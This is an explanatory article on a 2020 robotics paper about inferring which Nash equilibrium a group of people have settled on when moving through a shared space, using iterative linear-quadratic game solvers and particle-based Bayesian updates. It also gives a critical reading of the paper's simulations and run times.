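# Inference-based strategy alignment in differential games, by Lasse Peters, David Fridovich-Keil and colleagues

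## Why a robot among people faces several equilibria

Inference-based strategy alignment lets a robot moving among people work out which of several stable patterns of movement they have settled on, and then play its own part in that pattern without communicating with them. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) presented the method in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, a paper for AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. Lasse Peters was at Hamburg University of Technology, and Claire Tomlin, the third author, had hosted Peters as a visiting researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) describes the game solver that the method uses. David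 Fridovich-Keil, the second author of the 2020 paper, led the work on that solver and was also at Berkeley. Fridovich-Keil now directs a robotics laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. The fourth author, Zachary Sunberg, is at the University of Colorado Boulder.

The paper claims that a robot predicts people's paths more accurately if it infers which pattern they are following, and that it lowers everyone's cost, including its own, if it then joins that pattern. Both claims rest on simulations in which the humans were also simulated.

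Peters and colleagues use "alignment" to mean only that the robot matches its strategy to the joint behaviour the people around it have already chosen. They assume everyone's goals are known. In AI safety, the word usually refers to getting a machine to act on human values or intentions.

### Players, costs and strategies

A common way to steer a robot past people is to predict where they will go and then plan around the predictions. Peters (2026) explains in a doctoral dissertation, *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, that people react to the robot, so a prediction made before the robot has chosen its path leaves out part of what will shape their movement. Planners can account for these reactions by treating everybody's motion as a single optimisation problem, but then everybody in the model has to want the same thing, and nobody can nudge or block anybody else.

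A general-sum differential game keeps the reactions and the separate interests. It is a model in which several players steer a shared state through continuous time, each minimising its own cost, and one player's gain need not be another's loss. The joint state $x$ collects the positions, headings and speeds of all $N$ players. It changes according to

$$\dot{x} = f(t, x, u_1, \dots, u_N),$$

where $u_i$ is the control input of player $i$ (how hard to turn, how hard to accelerate). Each player adds up a running cost $g_i$ over a fixed horizon $T$:

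$$J_i = \int_0^T g_i(t, x, u_1, \dots, u_N)\, dt.$$

Every player's inputs affect $x$, and every player's cost depends on $x$, so no player can work out its best action without some idea of what the others will do.

Each player chooses a strategy, $u_i(t) = \gamma_i(t, x(t))$, a rule that gives the control input from the time and the current joint state. A strategy specifies a route and also what to do if another player is a metre away from where they should have been.

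A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can lower its own cost by changing its strategy alone. Writing $\gamma_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except player $i$, the condition is

$$J_i(\gamma_i^*, \gamma_{-i}^*) \le J_i(\gamma_i, \gamma_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $\gamma_i$. On the left is what player $i$ pays by sticking to the equilibrium, on the right what it pays by switching while the others stay put. Nothing in the inequality requires the outcome to be good for the group. It only rules out regret on the part of any single player.

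Finding such an equilibrium over all possible strategies is in general computationally intractable, so Peters and colleagues settle for a local Nash equilibrium, which has to pass the same test only for small changes of strategy. A pedestrian passing an oncoming stranger on the right meets this local condition if edging a little to either side would not help, even if passing on the left would have been better. The solver returns something weaker still, which they call an approximate local Nash equilibrium. It resembles a local Nash equilibrium but is not guaranteed to be one. No theorem guarantees that a given game has such an approximate equilibrium, though the solver found them in all of the paper's experiments.

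The robot usually finds several equilibria. One of them might be best for every player, but there may be no such equilibrium, or two may tie. Even if a single best one exists, the authors think it may be overly optimistic to expect people to find it.

### Two people in a corridor

In the smallest case, two people, A and B, walk towards each other down a corridor, and each can keep to their own right or left. The costs below are invented for illustration, with A's cost listed first.

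| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| **A keeps left** | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |

If both keep right or both keep left, they pass cleanly. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up on the same side of the corridor and block each other. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, because whoever switches alone raises their own cost from 1 to 10. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either person could lower their own cost by switching.

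Suppose A knows this whole table. A then knows where B is going and how much B dislikes a collision, but not which way B will step. If both toss a coin to decide, they block each other half the time, and each has an average cost of 5.5. In the terms used from here on, A has no objective uncertainty (not knowing the goals or cost functions of the others) but plenty of equilibrium uncertainty (not knowing which equilibrium they are following). Watching B's feet might help A predict the step, but learning more about B's goals would not.

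Pedestrians often have a convention about which side to pass on. *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* reports an experiment in Switzerland in which pairs of people avoiding each other in a narrow virtual corridor passed on the right in more than 95% of trials. In the real corridor in France that the experiment copied, 81% of subjects went right. Pedestrian flows in Japan keep to the left, according to *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density*. The preferred side is therefore partly a local custom, which a robot's cost function doesn't capture if it treats left and right alike. Peters and colleagues raise this case. A robot that infers the equilibrium can pick up the custom from the way people move, even though it isn't in the costs.

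Programming the custom into the robot might be enough for most two-person encounters in a corridor. But at 81%, the custom has many exceptions, and a rule about passing sides does not determine who goes first when three people cross an open square.

### Three agents crossing an open space

That crossing is the paper's running example. A robot and two humans share a space with no obstacles, and each wants to reach its own goal. All three move as "4D unicycles", a simple standard model in which agent $i$ has two position coordinates, a heading $\theta_i$ and a speed $v_i$. The agent always travels in the direction it faces, so its position changes at the rate $v_i\cos\theta_i$ along one axis and $v_i\sin\theta_i$ along the other.

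Each agent controls only its turning rate $\omega_i$ and acceleration $a_i$. It can't slide sideways, so it has to turn or change speed to get out of someone's way. With three agents, the joint state has twelve numbers and there are six control inputs.

Each agent's cost encodes four objectives:

- reach a preset goal by the end of the horizon
- use little control effort
- move slowly
- avoid collisions with the others

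The penalties for missing the goal, for control effort and for speed are quadratic, so one large error adds a far larger penalty than a few small ones. Penalties based on the distance between each pair of agents discourage collisions. Without them, each agent could solve its own problem and ignore the other two.

Each of the three pairs of agents has to settle how to pass. This is easy when both agents clearly prefer the same solution, but otherwise they have to negotiate in some way. In the corridor table, A and B don't care which side they use as long as they match, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had earlier solved a three-person hallway game from 500 random starting points. The results fell into distinct modes of interaction, and in each mode at least one player accepted a slightly higher cost to make room. They noted that players may prefer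 different equilibria and left the matter to future research.

### Orders of play, announcements and hand-written models

One way to remove the ambiguity is to use a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the leader picks an action while anticipating the follower's best response. Peters and colleagues reject this because earlier work had found that it makes the leader "undesirably aggressive". They cite *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* by Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), who simulated a self-driving car and a human driver. In the hardest merging case, the car started behind the human in the next lane and had to overtake and pull in ahead. When its planner modeled the human as adapting to each change in the car's planned path, the car pulled across before it had finished overtaking, and the two collided. Without this assumption, the car merged successfully.

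This is good evidence against assuming that people will see a robot's whole plan and make way for it, but weaker evidence against leader-follower models in general. Peters and colleagues describe the high-level planner of Fisac and colleagues as solving a Nash game, but Fisac and colleagues set it up as a leader-follower game too, with the human responding to the car's current action at each step. Peters and colleagues' other criticism seems more solid: the planner computes its solution on a grid of possible states, and such grids grow too quickly to handle many players.

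A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to assign the roles. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) point out in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* that two drivers who have not agreed on who leads can compute conflicting equilibria, and that without direct communication they cannot reach such an agreement. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) put the point to a physical test in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, using one-tenth-scale cars at an intersection. With one leader and one follower, the cars crossed in order. With two leaders they collided, and with two followers both stopped. (In their simulation of the two-leader case one car yielded, although the centres of the two cars still came within 2.3 cm of each other, which is hard to call a safe pass.)

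Dropping the roles did not solve the problem either. When both cars played a symmetric Nash strategy from equal starting positions, both gave way and stayed where they were. Starting one car 20 cm further back was enough to produce a passing order. So besides an equilibrium concept, a robot needs some way of settling on the same equilibrium as the other party.

Players could coordinate on one equilibrium by announcing their plans. If they had a strict hierarchy and those at the top declared their paths, each player below could plan around them in turn, and the game would reduce to a sequence of ordinary planning problems. Peters and colleagues object that this requires direct communication, and that humans and robots may struggle to explain their plans to each other.

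The remaining option is to skip the game and use a model of how people behave, either written by hand or learned from data. Peters and colleagues object that simple models may not match the real world, and that learned models have no guarantee of working in situations unlike their training data. Some planners of the time did infer which of several behaviours a person was following, but they chose from a library of hand-engineered strategies, which Peters and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The game approach derives the candidate behaviours from the costs. Those costs are still written by hand, though, and in the running example the robot is given everyone's goal. The designer still has to guess, but about people's preferences rather than their behaviour, which is probably better.

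### The humans agree first

Peters and colleagues instead propose a method that assumes the humans automatically agree among themselves on a local equilibrium of the game. They attribute this agreement to people's innate ability to communicate through subtle cues that are hard for robots to detect. They don't expect people to communicate as clearly with a robot, so the robot must do all the coordinating. It observes only the physical state $x$, and must use it to infer which equilibrium the humans have chosen and then follow its own strategy from that equilibrium.

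This lets the humans choose the equilibrium but does not give them right of way. Every equilibrium comes from a game that penalizes all players for getting too close, so the humans still bend their paths or slow down for the robot wherever their chosen equilibrium calls for it. In a leader-follower order with the humans as leaders, by contrast, the robot would do all the accommodating.

At about the same time, in June 2020, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) published *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, about people and robots pursuing separate goals in a shared workspace. Their robot also inferred the equilibrium as it went along. They hypothesized that each person chooses an equilibrium according to social norms and their own personality, whereas the method of Peters and colleagues requires all the humans to have already agreed on one.

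Anyone who has danced from side to side with a stranger on a pavement will doubt that people agree on an equilibrium so readily. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (2024) reproduces that dance in 500 simulated encounters between two pedestrians. It appeared when the two met head-on with the same tolerance for risk. In these symmetric encounters, the dance was rarer when the pedestrians shared an expectation about the passing side and more common when their expectations were opposed. While such a dance lasts, there is no agreed equilibrium for a robot to find. If the robot meets just one person, the assumption of agreement is only that this person has picked a side and kept to it.

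It is also not obvious that the robot should always follow. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes a study of people passing a robot in a hallway. When the robot's motion didn't signal a side, the human determined it, and most of those encounters ended on the conventional side (76% and 81% in the two versions tested). People nevertheless rated these robots lowest. A robot that signalled a side early through its motion coordinated better, even though the experimenters had assigned that side at random and it matched the convention only about half the time. The study is not a direct test of strategy alignment, because neither of the low-rated robots signalled a side and some of the discomfort may have come from a machine being in the way. But it suggests that a robot can propose an equilibrium by moving early and clearly, a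 possibility that Peters and colleagues left out when they ruled out communication.

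## How the robot infers the equilibrium and chooses its action

The robot infers which equilibrium the humans have agreed on from the way they move, because it cannot ask them. It solves the same game many times from different starting guesses to get a list of candidate equilibria. Every tenth of a second, it compares each candidate's prediction with what the humans did, weights the candidates accordingly, and plays its own part in the one with the largest weight.

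### Solving the game once

A computer can quickly find the Nash equilibria of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs by solving matrix equations. The three-agent crossing doesn't have this form, because an agent's velocity depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and the collision penalty is only piecewise quadratic. The solver of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore solves a series of linear-quadratic (LQ) games that each approximate the real one. It extends the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, a well-known method for steering a single agent, to several players with separate costs.

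The solver starts from a guess at everyone's strategies and simulates them. This gives a reference trajectory with states $\bar{x}(t)$ and inputs $\bar{u}_i(t)$. Close to that trajectory, small deviations $\delta x = x - \bar{x}$ and $\delta u_i = u_i - \bar{u}_i$ approximately obey linear dynamics:

$$\dot{\delta x} \approx A(t)\,\delta x + \sum_i B_i(t)\,\delta u_i.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B_i$ contain the derivatives of $f$ along the trajectory. The solver also replaces each running cost with a quadratic approximation. $Q_i$ describes how player $i$'s cost curves with the state, and $R_{ij}$ describes how it curves with player $j$'s input.

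It then solves this simpler game backwards from the end of the horizon, in small time steps. Suppose that from the next step onwards player $i$ still faces a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta x^\top Z_i\,\delta x$. Ignoring the linear terms in the costs for a moment, each player's best response has the form $\delta u_i = -P_i\,\delta x$, and the gains $P_i$ satisfy

$$(R_{ii} + B_i^\top Z_i B_i)\,P_i + B_i^\top Z_i \sum_{j \neq i} B_j P_j = B_i^\top Z_i A,$$

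where $A$ and $B_i$ are now the discrete-time versions. Player $i$'s equation contains everyone else's gains, so the solver has to find all of them together. It can then compute the remaining cost one step earlier,

$$Z_i^{\text{earlier}} = Q_i + \sum_j P_j^\top R_{ij} P_j + F^\top Z_i F, \qquad F = A - \sum_j B_j P_j,$$

and carry on back to the start. These are the coupled Riccati equations. Putting the linear terms back adds a correction $\alpha_i$, and the new strategy is

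$$\gamma_i(t, x) = \bar{u}_i(t) - P_i(t)\,\delta x(t) - \eta\,\alpha_i(t).$$

The gain $P_i$ sets how the player reacts when any player leaves the expected path, while $\alpha_i$ shifts that path. The step size $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. A full step of 1 often made the solver diverge, because the new trajectory was too far from the old one for the approximations to hold. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore used small steps (0.01, for example), simulated the new strategies, approximated the game again, and repeated this until the trajectory settled.

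The solver is not guaranteed to converge. With a single agent, one can check that every step improves the agent's objective. In a game, a step that helps one player may hurt another, so there is no single objective to minimize. Still, the solver did well in practice, failing to converge from only 6 of 500 random starts in the three-person hallway game.

The solver converges to a Nash equilibrium of the last LQ approximation. That approximation leaves out some ways one player's inputs affect another's costs, so the result may not be even a local Nash equilibrium of the real game. According to *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024), earlier theory showed that the end points of such solvers approximately satisfy the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium. But these conditions only require each player's cost to be flat for tiny changes, which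 can also be true at a maximum.

In *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) explain that the exact equilibrium conditions involve nested derivatives of the players' future strategies, which soon become intractable to compute. They simplify the conditions and call the resulting solutions "quasi-Nash" equilibria. They also note that a game may have no feedback equilibrium if the costs are not convex.

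### A change of coordinates

For games with five players, Peters and colleagues used a variant of the solver. Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019), in *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, noticed that the unicycle's dynamics become exactly linear in the right coordinates. Instead of heading and speed, they track the agent's velocity along each axis, and instead of turning rate and acceleration along the path, they let the player choose its acceleration along each axis, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The real controls follow from

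$$\omega = \frac{-z_1 \sin\theta + z_2 \cos\theta}{v}, \qquad a = z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta.$$

Only the costs now need approximating, so the solver can take larger steps. In tests of 324 combinations of solver settings on a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, the new version converged much more reliably than the original.

However, the formula for $\omega$ divides by the speed $v$, so it breaks down when an agent stops, and slowing almost to a standstill is a common way to let somebody pass. Peters and colleagues added costs that keep the agents away from such points. The change of coordinates can also distort existing costs. For example, a quadratic penalty on the gap between a player's speed and a preferred speed stops being smooth near zero velocity. They avoided this by writing the objectives directly in the new coordinates.

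### From seeds to particles

The solver is deterministic, so it always reaches the same solution from the same initial state and seed strategies. Peters and colleagues have no list of equilibria to choose from, so they represent an equilibrium by a set of seed strategies, one per player, that leads to it. Another solver would also work if it could reliably return to a particular equilibrium in this way and was fast enough to solve many games at every planning step.

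In their experiments, each player's seed was

$$\gamma_{i,0}(t, x) = \left[\beta_\omega \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right);\ \beta_a \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right],$$

with the turning parameter $\beta_\omega$ and the acceleration parameter $\beta_a$ drawn from uniform distributions. The cosine is positive in the first half of the horizon and negative in the second, so the player turns one way and then back by the same amount, which traces an S-shaped path. It also speeds up and then slows down, or the reverse. Each seed therefore amounts to a crude suggestion about which side to take and whether to hurry, and the solver turns a set of these suggestions into a consistent solution. The state $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a seed contains no reactions to other players. Those come from the solver.

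Each solution, with its weight, is a particle. Peters and colleagues used 50 particles for three players and 150 for five.

### The exact update

Even with perfect measurements of everyone's position and speed, which Peters and colleagues assume, the robot can't simply cross off every equilibrium that fails to match. Real people will not follow an equilibrium strategy exactly, the costs and dynamics in the model will be somewhat wrong, and the solver stops within a tolerance rather than at an exact answer. So the robot keeps a belief $b_t(k)$, the probability that the humans are following equilibrium $k$ at time $t$. After it observes a new state $x_{t+1}$, the exact Bayesian update for each equilibrium $k'$ that they might now be following is

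$$b_{t+1}(k') \propto \int_{\mathcal{K}} b_t(k) \int_{\mathcal{X}} p(k', \hat{x} \mid k, x_t, u_{t+1})\; p(x_{t+1} \mid \hat{x})\; d\hat{x}\, dk.$$

The first term, $b_t(k)$, is the old belief. The middle term is the probability, given the robot's input, that the humans, having followed $k$, now follow $k'$ and that this would bring everyone to the state $\hat{x}$. This term allows the equilibrium to change because the humans adjust their strategies to what the robot does. The last term is the probability of seeing the actual state $x_{t+1}$ when the model predicted $\hat{x}$. The integrals sum over every earlier equilibrium and every predicted state, and $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to a total of one.

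The formula is standard Bayesian inference, but evaluating it would require listing the set $\mathcal{K}$ of all equilibria, which is in general intractable. Peters and colleagues replace the full set with the sampled particles. This technique is similar to particle filtering, which robots commonly use to estimate their position from noisy sensors.

### One round of the algorithm

Before the encounter, the robot samples $K$ sets of seed strategies, solves the game from each, and gives every particle a weight of 1. At each time step it then does the following:

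1. It observes the current state $x(t)$.
2. For each particle $k$, it solves the game again from the previous state $x(t-1)$, using that particle's last solution as the starting guess. This is much faster than starting afresh.
3. It predicts where everyone should be by now if the humans had followed particle $k$:

$$\hat{x}^{(k)} = x(t-1) + \int_{t-1}^{t} f\big(\tau, x(\tau), u_1(\tau), \gamma_{-1}^{(k)}(x(\tau))\big)\, d\tau.$$

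4. It multiplies the particle's weight by the likelihood of the observed state, $w^{(k)} \leftarrow w^{(k)}\, p(x(t) \mid \hat{x}^{(k)})$. The likelihood is a Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(\hat{x}^{(k)}, \epsilon_O I)$, centred on the prediction.
5. It merges particles whose trajectories are so close that they represent the same equilibrium, and combines their weights.
6. It picks the particle with the largest weight, $k_{\text{MAP}}$, and applies its own strategy from that particle, $u_1(t) = \gamma_1^{(k_{\text{MAP}})}(x(t), t)$.

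The prediction in step 3 uses the particle's inputs for the humans and the input $u_1$ that the robot actually applied. If it used the particle's input for the robot too, a particle with accurate inputs for the humans would lose weight merely because the robot had been following a different particle.

Step 2 goes back to $x(t-1)$ so that the robot can compare the latest movement with what each equilibrium would have predicted beforehand. The strategy it applies in step 6 therefore comes from a solution that is one step old, but the robot can still use it in the new state because a strategy gives an action for any state.

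Peters and colleagues call their choice of a Gaussian somewhat arbitrary. The Gaussian has to account for human variation, modelling errors and numerical error together, and they used it because it is standard when little is known about the shape of the error.

### How quickly the weights separate

As an illustration, take two particles, A and B, with equal weights. A predicts a person's speed exactly at every step. B is off by 0.1 m/s every time, and both are right about everything else. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian, each step adds

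$$\frac{0.1^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of A. Peters and colleagues set $\epsilon_O = 0.1$. If that is the variance, the log-odds grow by 0.05 a step, and since $\ln 20 \approx 3$, the robot needs about 60 steps, or six seconds, to reach odds of 20 to 1. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the variance is 0.01, the log-odds grow by 0.5 a step, and 6 steps are enough.

The notation $\mathcal{N}(\hat{x}, \epsilon_O I)$ normally means that $\epsilon_O$ is a variance, but the paper lists it among its parameters only as "observation noise", without a unit. The documentation of *GameInference.jl*, the code published with the paper, describes a five-player example in which the robot recovers the humans' equilibrium after a few time steps. This sounds more like the faster case, although larger prediction errors, or errors about several people at once, would also speed up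 the inference.

An error of 0.1 m/s is larger than it looks because every prediction starts from the last observed state. To be off by that much, B must have been wrong about the person's acceleration by 1 m/s², which is a lot for somebody walking. The resulting error in position is only 5 mm, so nearly all the evidence comes from speed and, when people turn, heading. If B's error were half as large, the evidence would build up a quarter as fast, and reaching 20 to 1 odds with the larger variance would take 24 seconds, longer than the ten seconds the simulated encounters lasted.

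From the start, the robot acts on the particle with the largest weight, without waiting for such odds. If the initial weights are equal and no particles have merged, this is the particle with the smallest sum of squared errors so far, whatever the value of $\epsilon_O$.

### What the choice of seeds decides

The value of $\epsilon_O$ begins to matter when particles merge. Peters and colleagues write that the weights of duplicates "are combined" but don't say how. If the robot adds them, the natural way to preserve total probability, an equilibrium that many seeds reach starts with more weight. Suppose 20 seeds lead to B's equilibrium and one to A's. In the example above, A would need 60 steps to match B's weight if 0.1 is a variance, and 6 if it is a standard deviation. Until then, the robot would act on the wrong equilibrium even though A's predictions had been perfect.

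Adding the weights makes the seed distribution act as a prior, an estimate of how likely each equilibrium is before anyone moves. This isn't wrong in itself, but the number of seeds leading to an equilibrium depends on the solver and the range of the sampled parameters, neither of which has much to do with how people walk. Uniform sampling doesn't account for walking habits, though a designer who knew that people in some building keep to the right could choose the seeds to reflect that.

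An equilibrium that no seed reaches gets no weight, so the robot can never infer it. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the method's performance in other settings depends on finding a suitable seed distribution, which they did not find difficult for their own experiments. If 5% of random seeds lead to a particular equilibrium, 50 seeds will all miss it about 8% of the time, rising to about 36% if only 2% of seeds lead to it.

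The robot has no direct way of noticing when all the particles predict badly, because the weights only compare them with each other. The least bad particle may still end up with nearly all the probability. Re-solving from the observed state limits the damage, since each new plan at least starts from where people actually are.

The algorithm adds no new seeds later. It also never discounts old evidence, which is a problem if people change their minds. If they follow one equilibrium for three seconds and then switch to another, the robot may need roughly three seconds of equally strong evidence before it considers the new one as likely as the old, and the encounter could be over by then. Peters and colleagues suggest that resampling, a standard particle-filter technique that replaces unlikely particles with copies of likelier ones, could help. Copying would not restore an equilibrium that had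 already disappeared from the set, so the robot would also need some new seeds.

### Acting on a single equilibrium

When the robot chooses an action, it has a set of weighted possibilities, or particles, but it uses only the one with the most weight. For example, three particles might remain at the crossing. In one, with 40% of the weight, the robot goes first. In the other two, with 30% each, a human goes first, and they differ only in what the third agent does. The robot goes first, although it believes there is a 60% chance that a human will.

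Averaging the equilibrium strategies would be worse, because their mean is usually not something a person would do. Peters and colleagues reject averaging for this reason. If half the weight is on passing a person to the left and half to the right, for example, the average strategy leads straight at them.

A more promising alternative comes from the study of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), problems in which an agent has to act without knowing the true state. Here the hidden part of the state is the humans' choice of equilibrium. One common approximation, QMDP, asks how costly each action would be if all uncertainty disappeared right after it, and weights the answers by the current belief:

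$$u_1 = \arg\min_u \sum_k P(k)\, Q_k(x, u).$$

Here $P(k)$ is particle $k$'s share of the total weight, and $Q_k(x, u)$ is the cost of doing $u$ now and then acting as well as possible, knowing that $k$ is true. In the example with three particles, QMDP could make the robot slow down if going first would have a very high cost in the 60% of cases where a human also goes first. Peters and colleagues decided against QMDP because of the computing time needed to test every possible control input against all the strategies that the others might follow, but they named a generalised form of it as the first thing to try next.

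QMDP would still give the robot no reason to seek information, because it assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear. Sometimes the robot would do well to slow down for half a second to see what a person does, or move slightly to one side to see whether they respond. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) calls planning with such future observations in mind active information gathering, and planning without them passive. The method of Peters and colleagues is passive, because the robot learns from what it sees but never chooses an action for what it might learn. This is hard to fix, and Peters writes in the 2026 dissertation that even the later planners described there don't consider how the robot's actions might affect what it can infer afterwards.

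### No guarantee against collisions

All these games penalize players for getting too close but do not forbid it, so the solver can trade this penalty against the others. In the hallway game, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues wanted people to stay at least 1 m apart, and the penalty for being closer grew with the square of the shortfall, so it stayed finite even at zero distance. In 5 of the 500 runs, the solver converged to an unusual solution in which players came within 0.5 m of each other. If a robot sampled such a solution, the algorithm would not remove it, and would give it more weight if a person happened to walk that way.

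Laine and colleagues later developed a solver that handles hard constraints, including limits on the state, so a minimum distance can be a condition on the solution instead of a term in the cost function. But the constraint applies to the trajectories in the model, so a robot that has picked the wrong equilibrium may keep the minimum distance from the person's predicted position and still collide with them.

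## What the simulations showed

Peters and colleagues first checked that the crossing has several equilibria. They then tested the inference by having a robot watch three simulated people and predict their paths, and finally by having it move among them. Each simulated encounter lasted ten seconds, and the robot looked ten seconds ahead.

### Counting the equilibria

Peters and colleagues found the equilibria by solving the game from many random seeds and sorting the resulting trajectories with k-means clustering, which divides data into a chosen number of similar groups. For two players whose paths cross, the trajectories fell into two groups. In one, player 1 speeds up and player 2 approaches slowly to let it pass. In the other, they swap roles. Both players also bend their paths slightly to make room.

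Whoever passes first does slightly better than the player who has to slow down and wait, so neither equilibrium is better for both players. Each player here prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first, whereas A and B in the corridor have no preference.

With three players, the simulations produced eight kinds of equilibrium. In two of these, everybody moves around the centre, either clockwise or counterclockwise, at almost constant speed and with equal detours. In the other six, the players cross one after another, with one equilibrium for each of the $3! = 6$ possible orders. The first player accelerates straight towards its goal, the second follows at a moderate speed with a small detour, and the third approaches slowly and waits for the others before continuing.

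Counting the ways the players can pass each other also gives eight, which suggests that the number of groups comes from the game rather than from the analyst's choice in k-means. Each of the three pairs has to settle which player passes in front, so there are $2^3 = 8$ combinations. Six of them put the players in a consistent order. In the other two, A passes in front of B, B in front of C, and C in front of A, or the reverse. Each player then gives way to one neighbour and goes ahead of the other, which produces the circular motion.

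The two circular motions had the lowest costs for all three players, so people who all wanted the best outcome would still have to agree on a direction. If people are crossing one after another instead, a robot can align itself perfectly with them and help carry out a plan that has higher costs for everyone than circling would. The algorithm has no step in which the robot tries to move the group to a better equilibrium.

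Five players form ten pairs, so the same reasoning gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Peters and colleagues did not count the equilibria for five players, and many of these combinations may not be equilibria. The large number of combinations supports their argument that writing a behaviour by hand for every case soon becomes impractical.

### Predicting without taking part

In the prediction test, the robot observed three players following one equilibrium and controlled none of them. It received their exact state every 0.1 s and used 50 particles to predict all their paths for the next ten seconds. The baseline predicted from a single equilibrium chosen at random. It also solved the game again after each observation, so its predictions always started from the players' current state, but it did not account for the possibility that they were following a different equilibrium.

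Peters and colleagues measured the mean squared error

$$E\left[\lVert p - \hat{p} \rVert^2\right],$$

where $p$ contains the true position coordinates of all three players and $\hat{p}$ the predicted ones. Over 100 simulations, both methods had a low error at the beginning and end of the prediction horizon, and inference reduced the error significantly in between.

The low error at the beginning is unsurprising, since the robot knows where everyone is and nobody gets far in half a second. Knowing everyone's goal helps the robot at the end, because all the equilibria lead to the same goals. In the middle, one equilibrium may have a person already past the centre while another has the same person still waiting to cross. A wrong guess about the equilibrium therefore produces the largest error at this stage, when people are also most likely to get in each other's way.

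The paper shows these errors only in a plot, whose vertical axis runs to about 1 m². Each error is a total for three players, so an error of 1 m², split equally, would put each predicted position about 0.58 m off. Even the baseline's errors were therefore modest for people crossing an area roughly 10 m wide, though 0.58 m could easily be the difference between passing in front of somebody and walking into them. If the average includes predictions made late in the encounter, after everyone has passed, the errors before the crossing were probably larger.

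The good result at the far end of the horizon depends on the robot knowing people's goals. If it had to guess where they were going, its errors would probably grow the further ahead it looked, even if it had identified the right order of passing.

### Walking among the simulated humans

The robot then took part as player 1. In each run, Peters and colleagues selected an equilibrium at random for the humans. They compared the aligned robot with one that chose its own equilibrium at random at the start and kept to it. The humans and the robot all solved the game again after every time step.

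Across 100 simulations with three players, alignment lowered costs for the robot and both humans. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the robot acting more predictably. A robot that plays its part in the humans' equilibrium is roughly where they planned for it to be, so they have less need to brake or swerve.

The robot could need several seconds of a ten-second encounter to tell similar equilibria apart. Since the costs still fell, it must usually have found a suitable equilibrium early enough to benefit.

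With five players, 150 particles and the version of the solver that uses linear coordinates, alignment again lowered the costs over 100 simulations. The robot's own improvement was larger than with three players. Peters and colleagues explain that in a more complex game, a robot choosing at random is less likely to pick a compatible strategy. With three players, the robot is in two pairs, so if every combination were equally likely, a random choice would fit both humans roughly one time in four. With five players, it is in four pairs, and the chance falls to about one in sixteen.

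The size of the gains is harder to judge. Peters and colleagues call the improvements significant but give no averages, percentages or statistical tests for them. They show the costs only as plots of their distribution, with axes from 600 to 1,600 for three players and from 750 to 2,500 for five. The three-player and five-player costs are not comparable, because the five-player game uses different coordinates for its objectives. According to the documentation of *GameInference.jl*, a separate repository holds the raw results, so someone could calculate the missing figures.

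Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because the cost adds together penalties for missing the goal, effort, speed and coming too close. A lower total could mean that the players kept a safer distance, or only that they braked less. Peters and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in a collision, how close the players came to each other or how long they took to reach their goals, which is probably what a person sharing a room with the robot would most want to know.

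### Run times

The robot has 0.1 s for each step. Peters and colleagues ran all the particles on a single thread, so the computer solved the games one after another. The table lists their measurements and some totals calculated from them, namely the times for solving all particles from scratch and the three-player time for updating all of them.

| | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 50 | 150 |
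| Solving one game from scratch | 50 ms | 285 ms |
| Solving all particles from scratch | 2.5 s | 43 s |
| Updating one particle | just under 2 ms | 131 ms |
| Updating all particles | just under 0.1 s | 19.7 s |
| Average step once particles merge or drop out | not reported | 3.2 s |

With three players, the updates take almost the whole time step while all 50 particles remain, and less as duplicates merge. The robot also needs about 2.5 s to set up the particles before it can start. A simulation can pause during this setup, but real people would keep walking, and a robot that met somebody new would have to set up a new game while moving.

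With five players, the average step took 3.2 s to compute, 32 times too long for real time, so a ten-second encounter took more than five minutes. That average corresponds to updating about 24 particles per step, so most of the original 150 had merged or dropped out as the robot grew more confident. The slowest steps came early, when the robot knows least and most needs to decide quickly.

Peters and colleagues point out that the particles are independent, so a computer could update many at once. This would help a great deal, but updating even one particle took 131 ms, so the robot would miss the 100 ms deadline even if every particle had its own processor core. It would also need a faster solver or a longer time step.

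Some of the slowdown comes from the larger game. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues state that the computation in solvers of this kind grows with the cube of the number of players and the cube of the state dimension. Each new player adds four numbers to the state, so going from three players to five multiplies the computation by about $(5/3)^6 \approx 21$. The time to update a particle grew about 65-fold. The updates may also have needed more iterations, though the comparison is rough because the two games used different versions of the solver. Reusing the previous solution made the solver about 25 times faster with three players but only about twice as fast with five.

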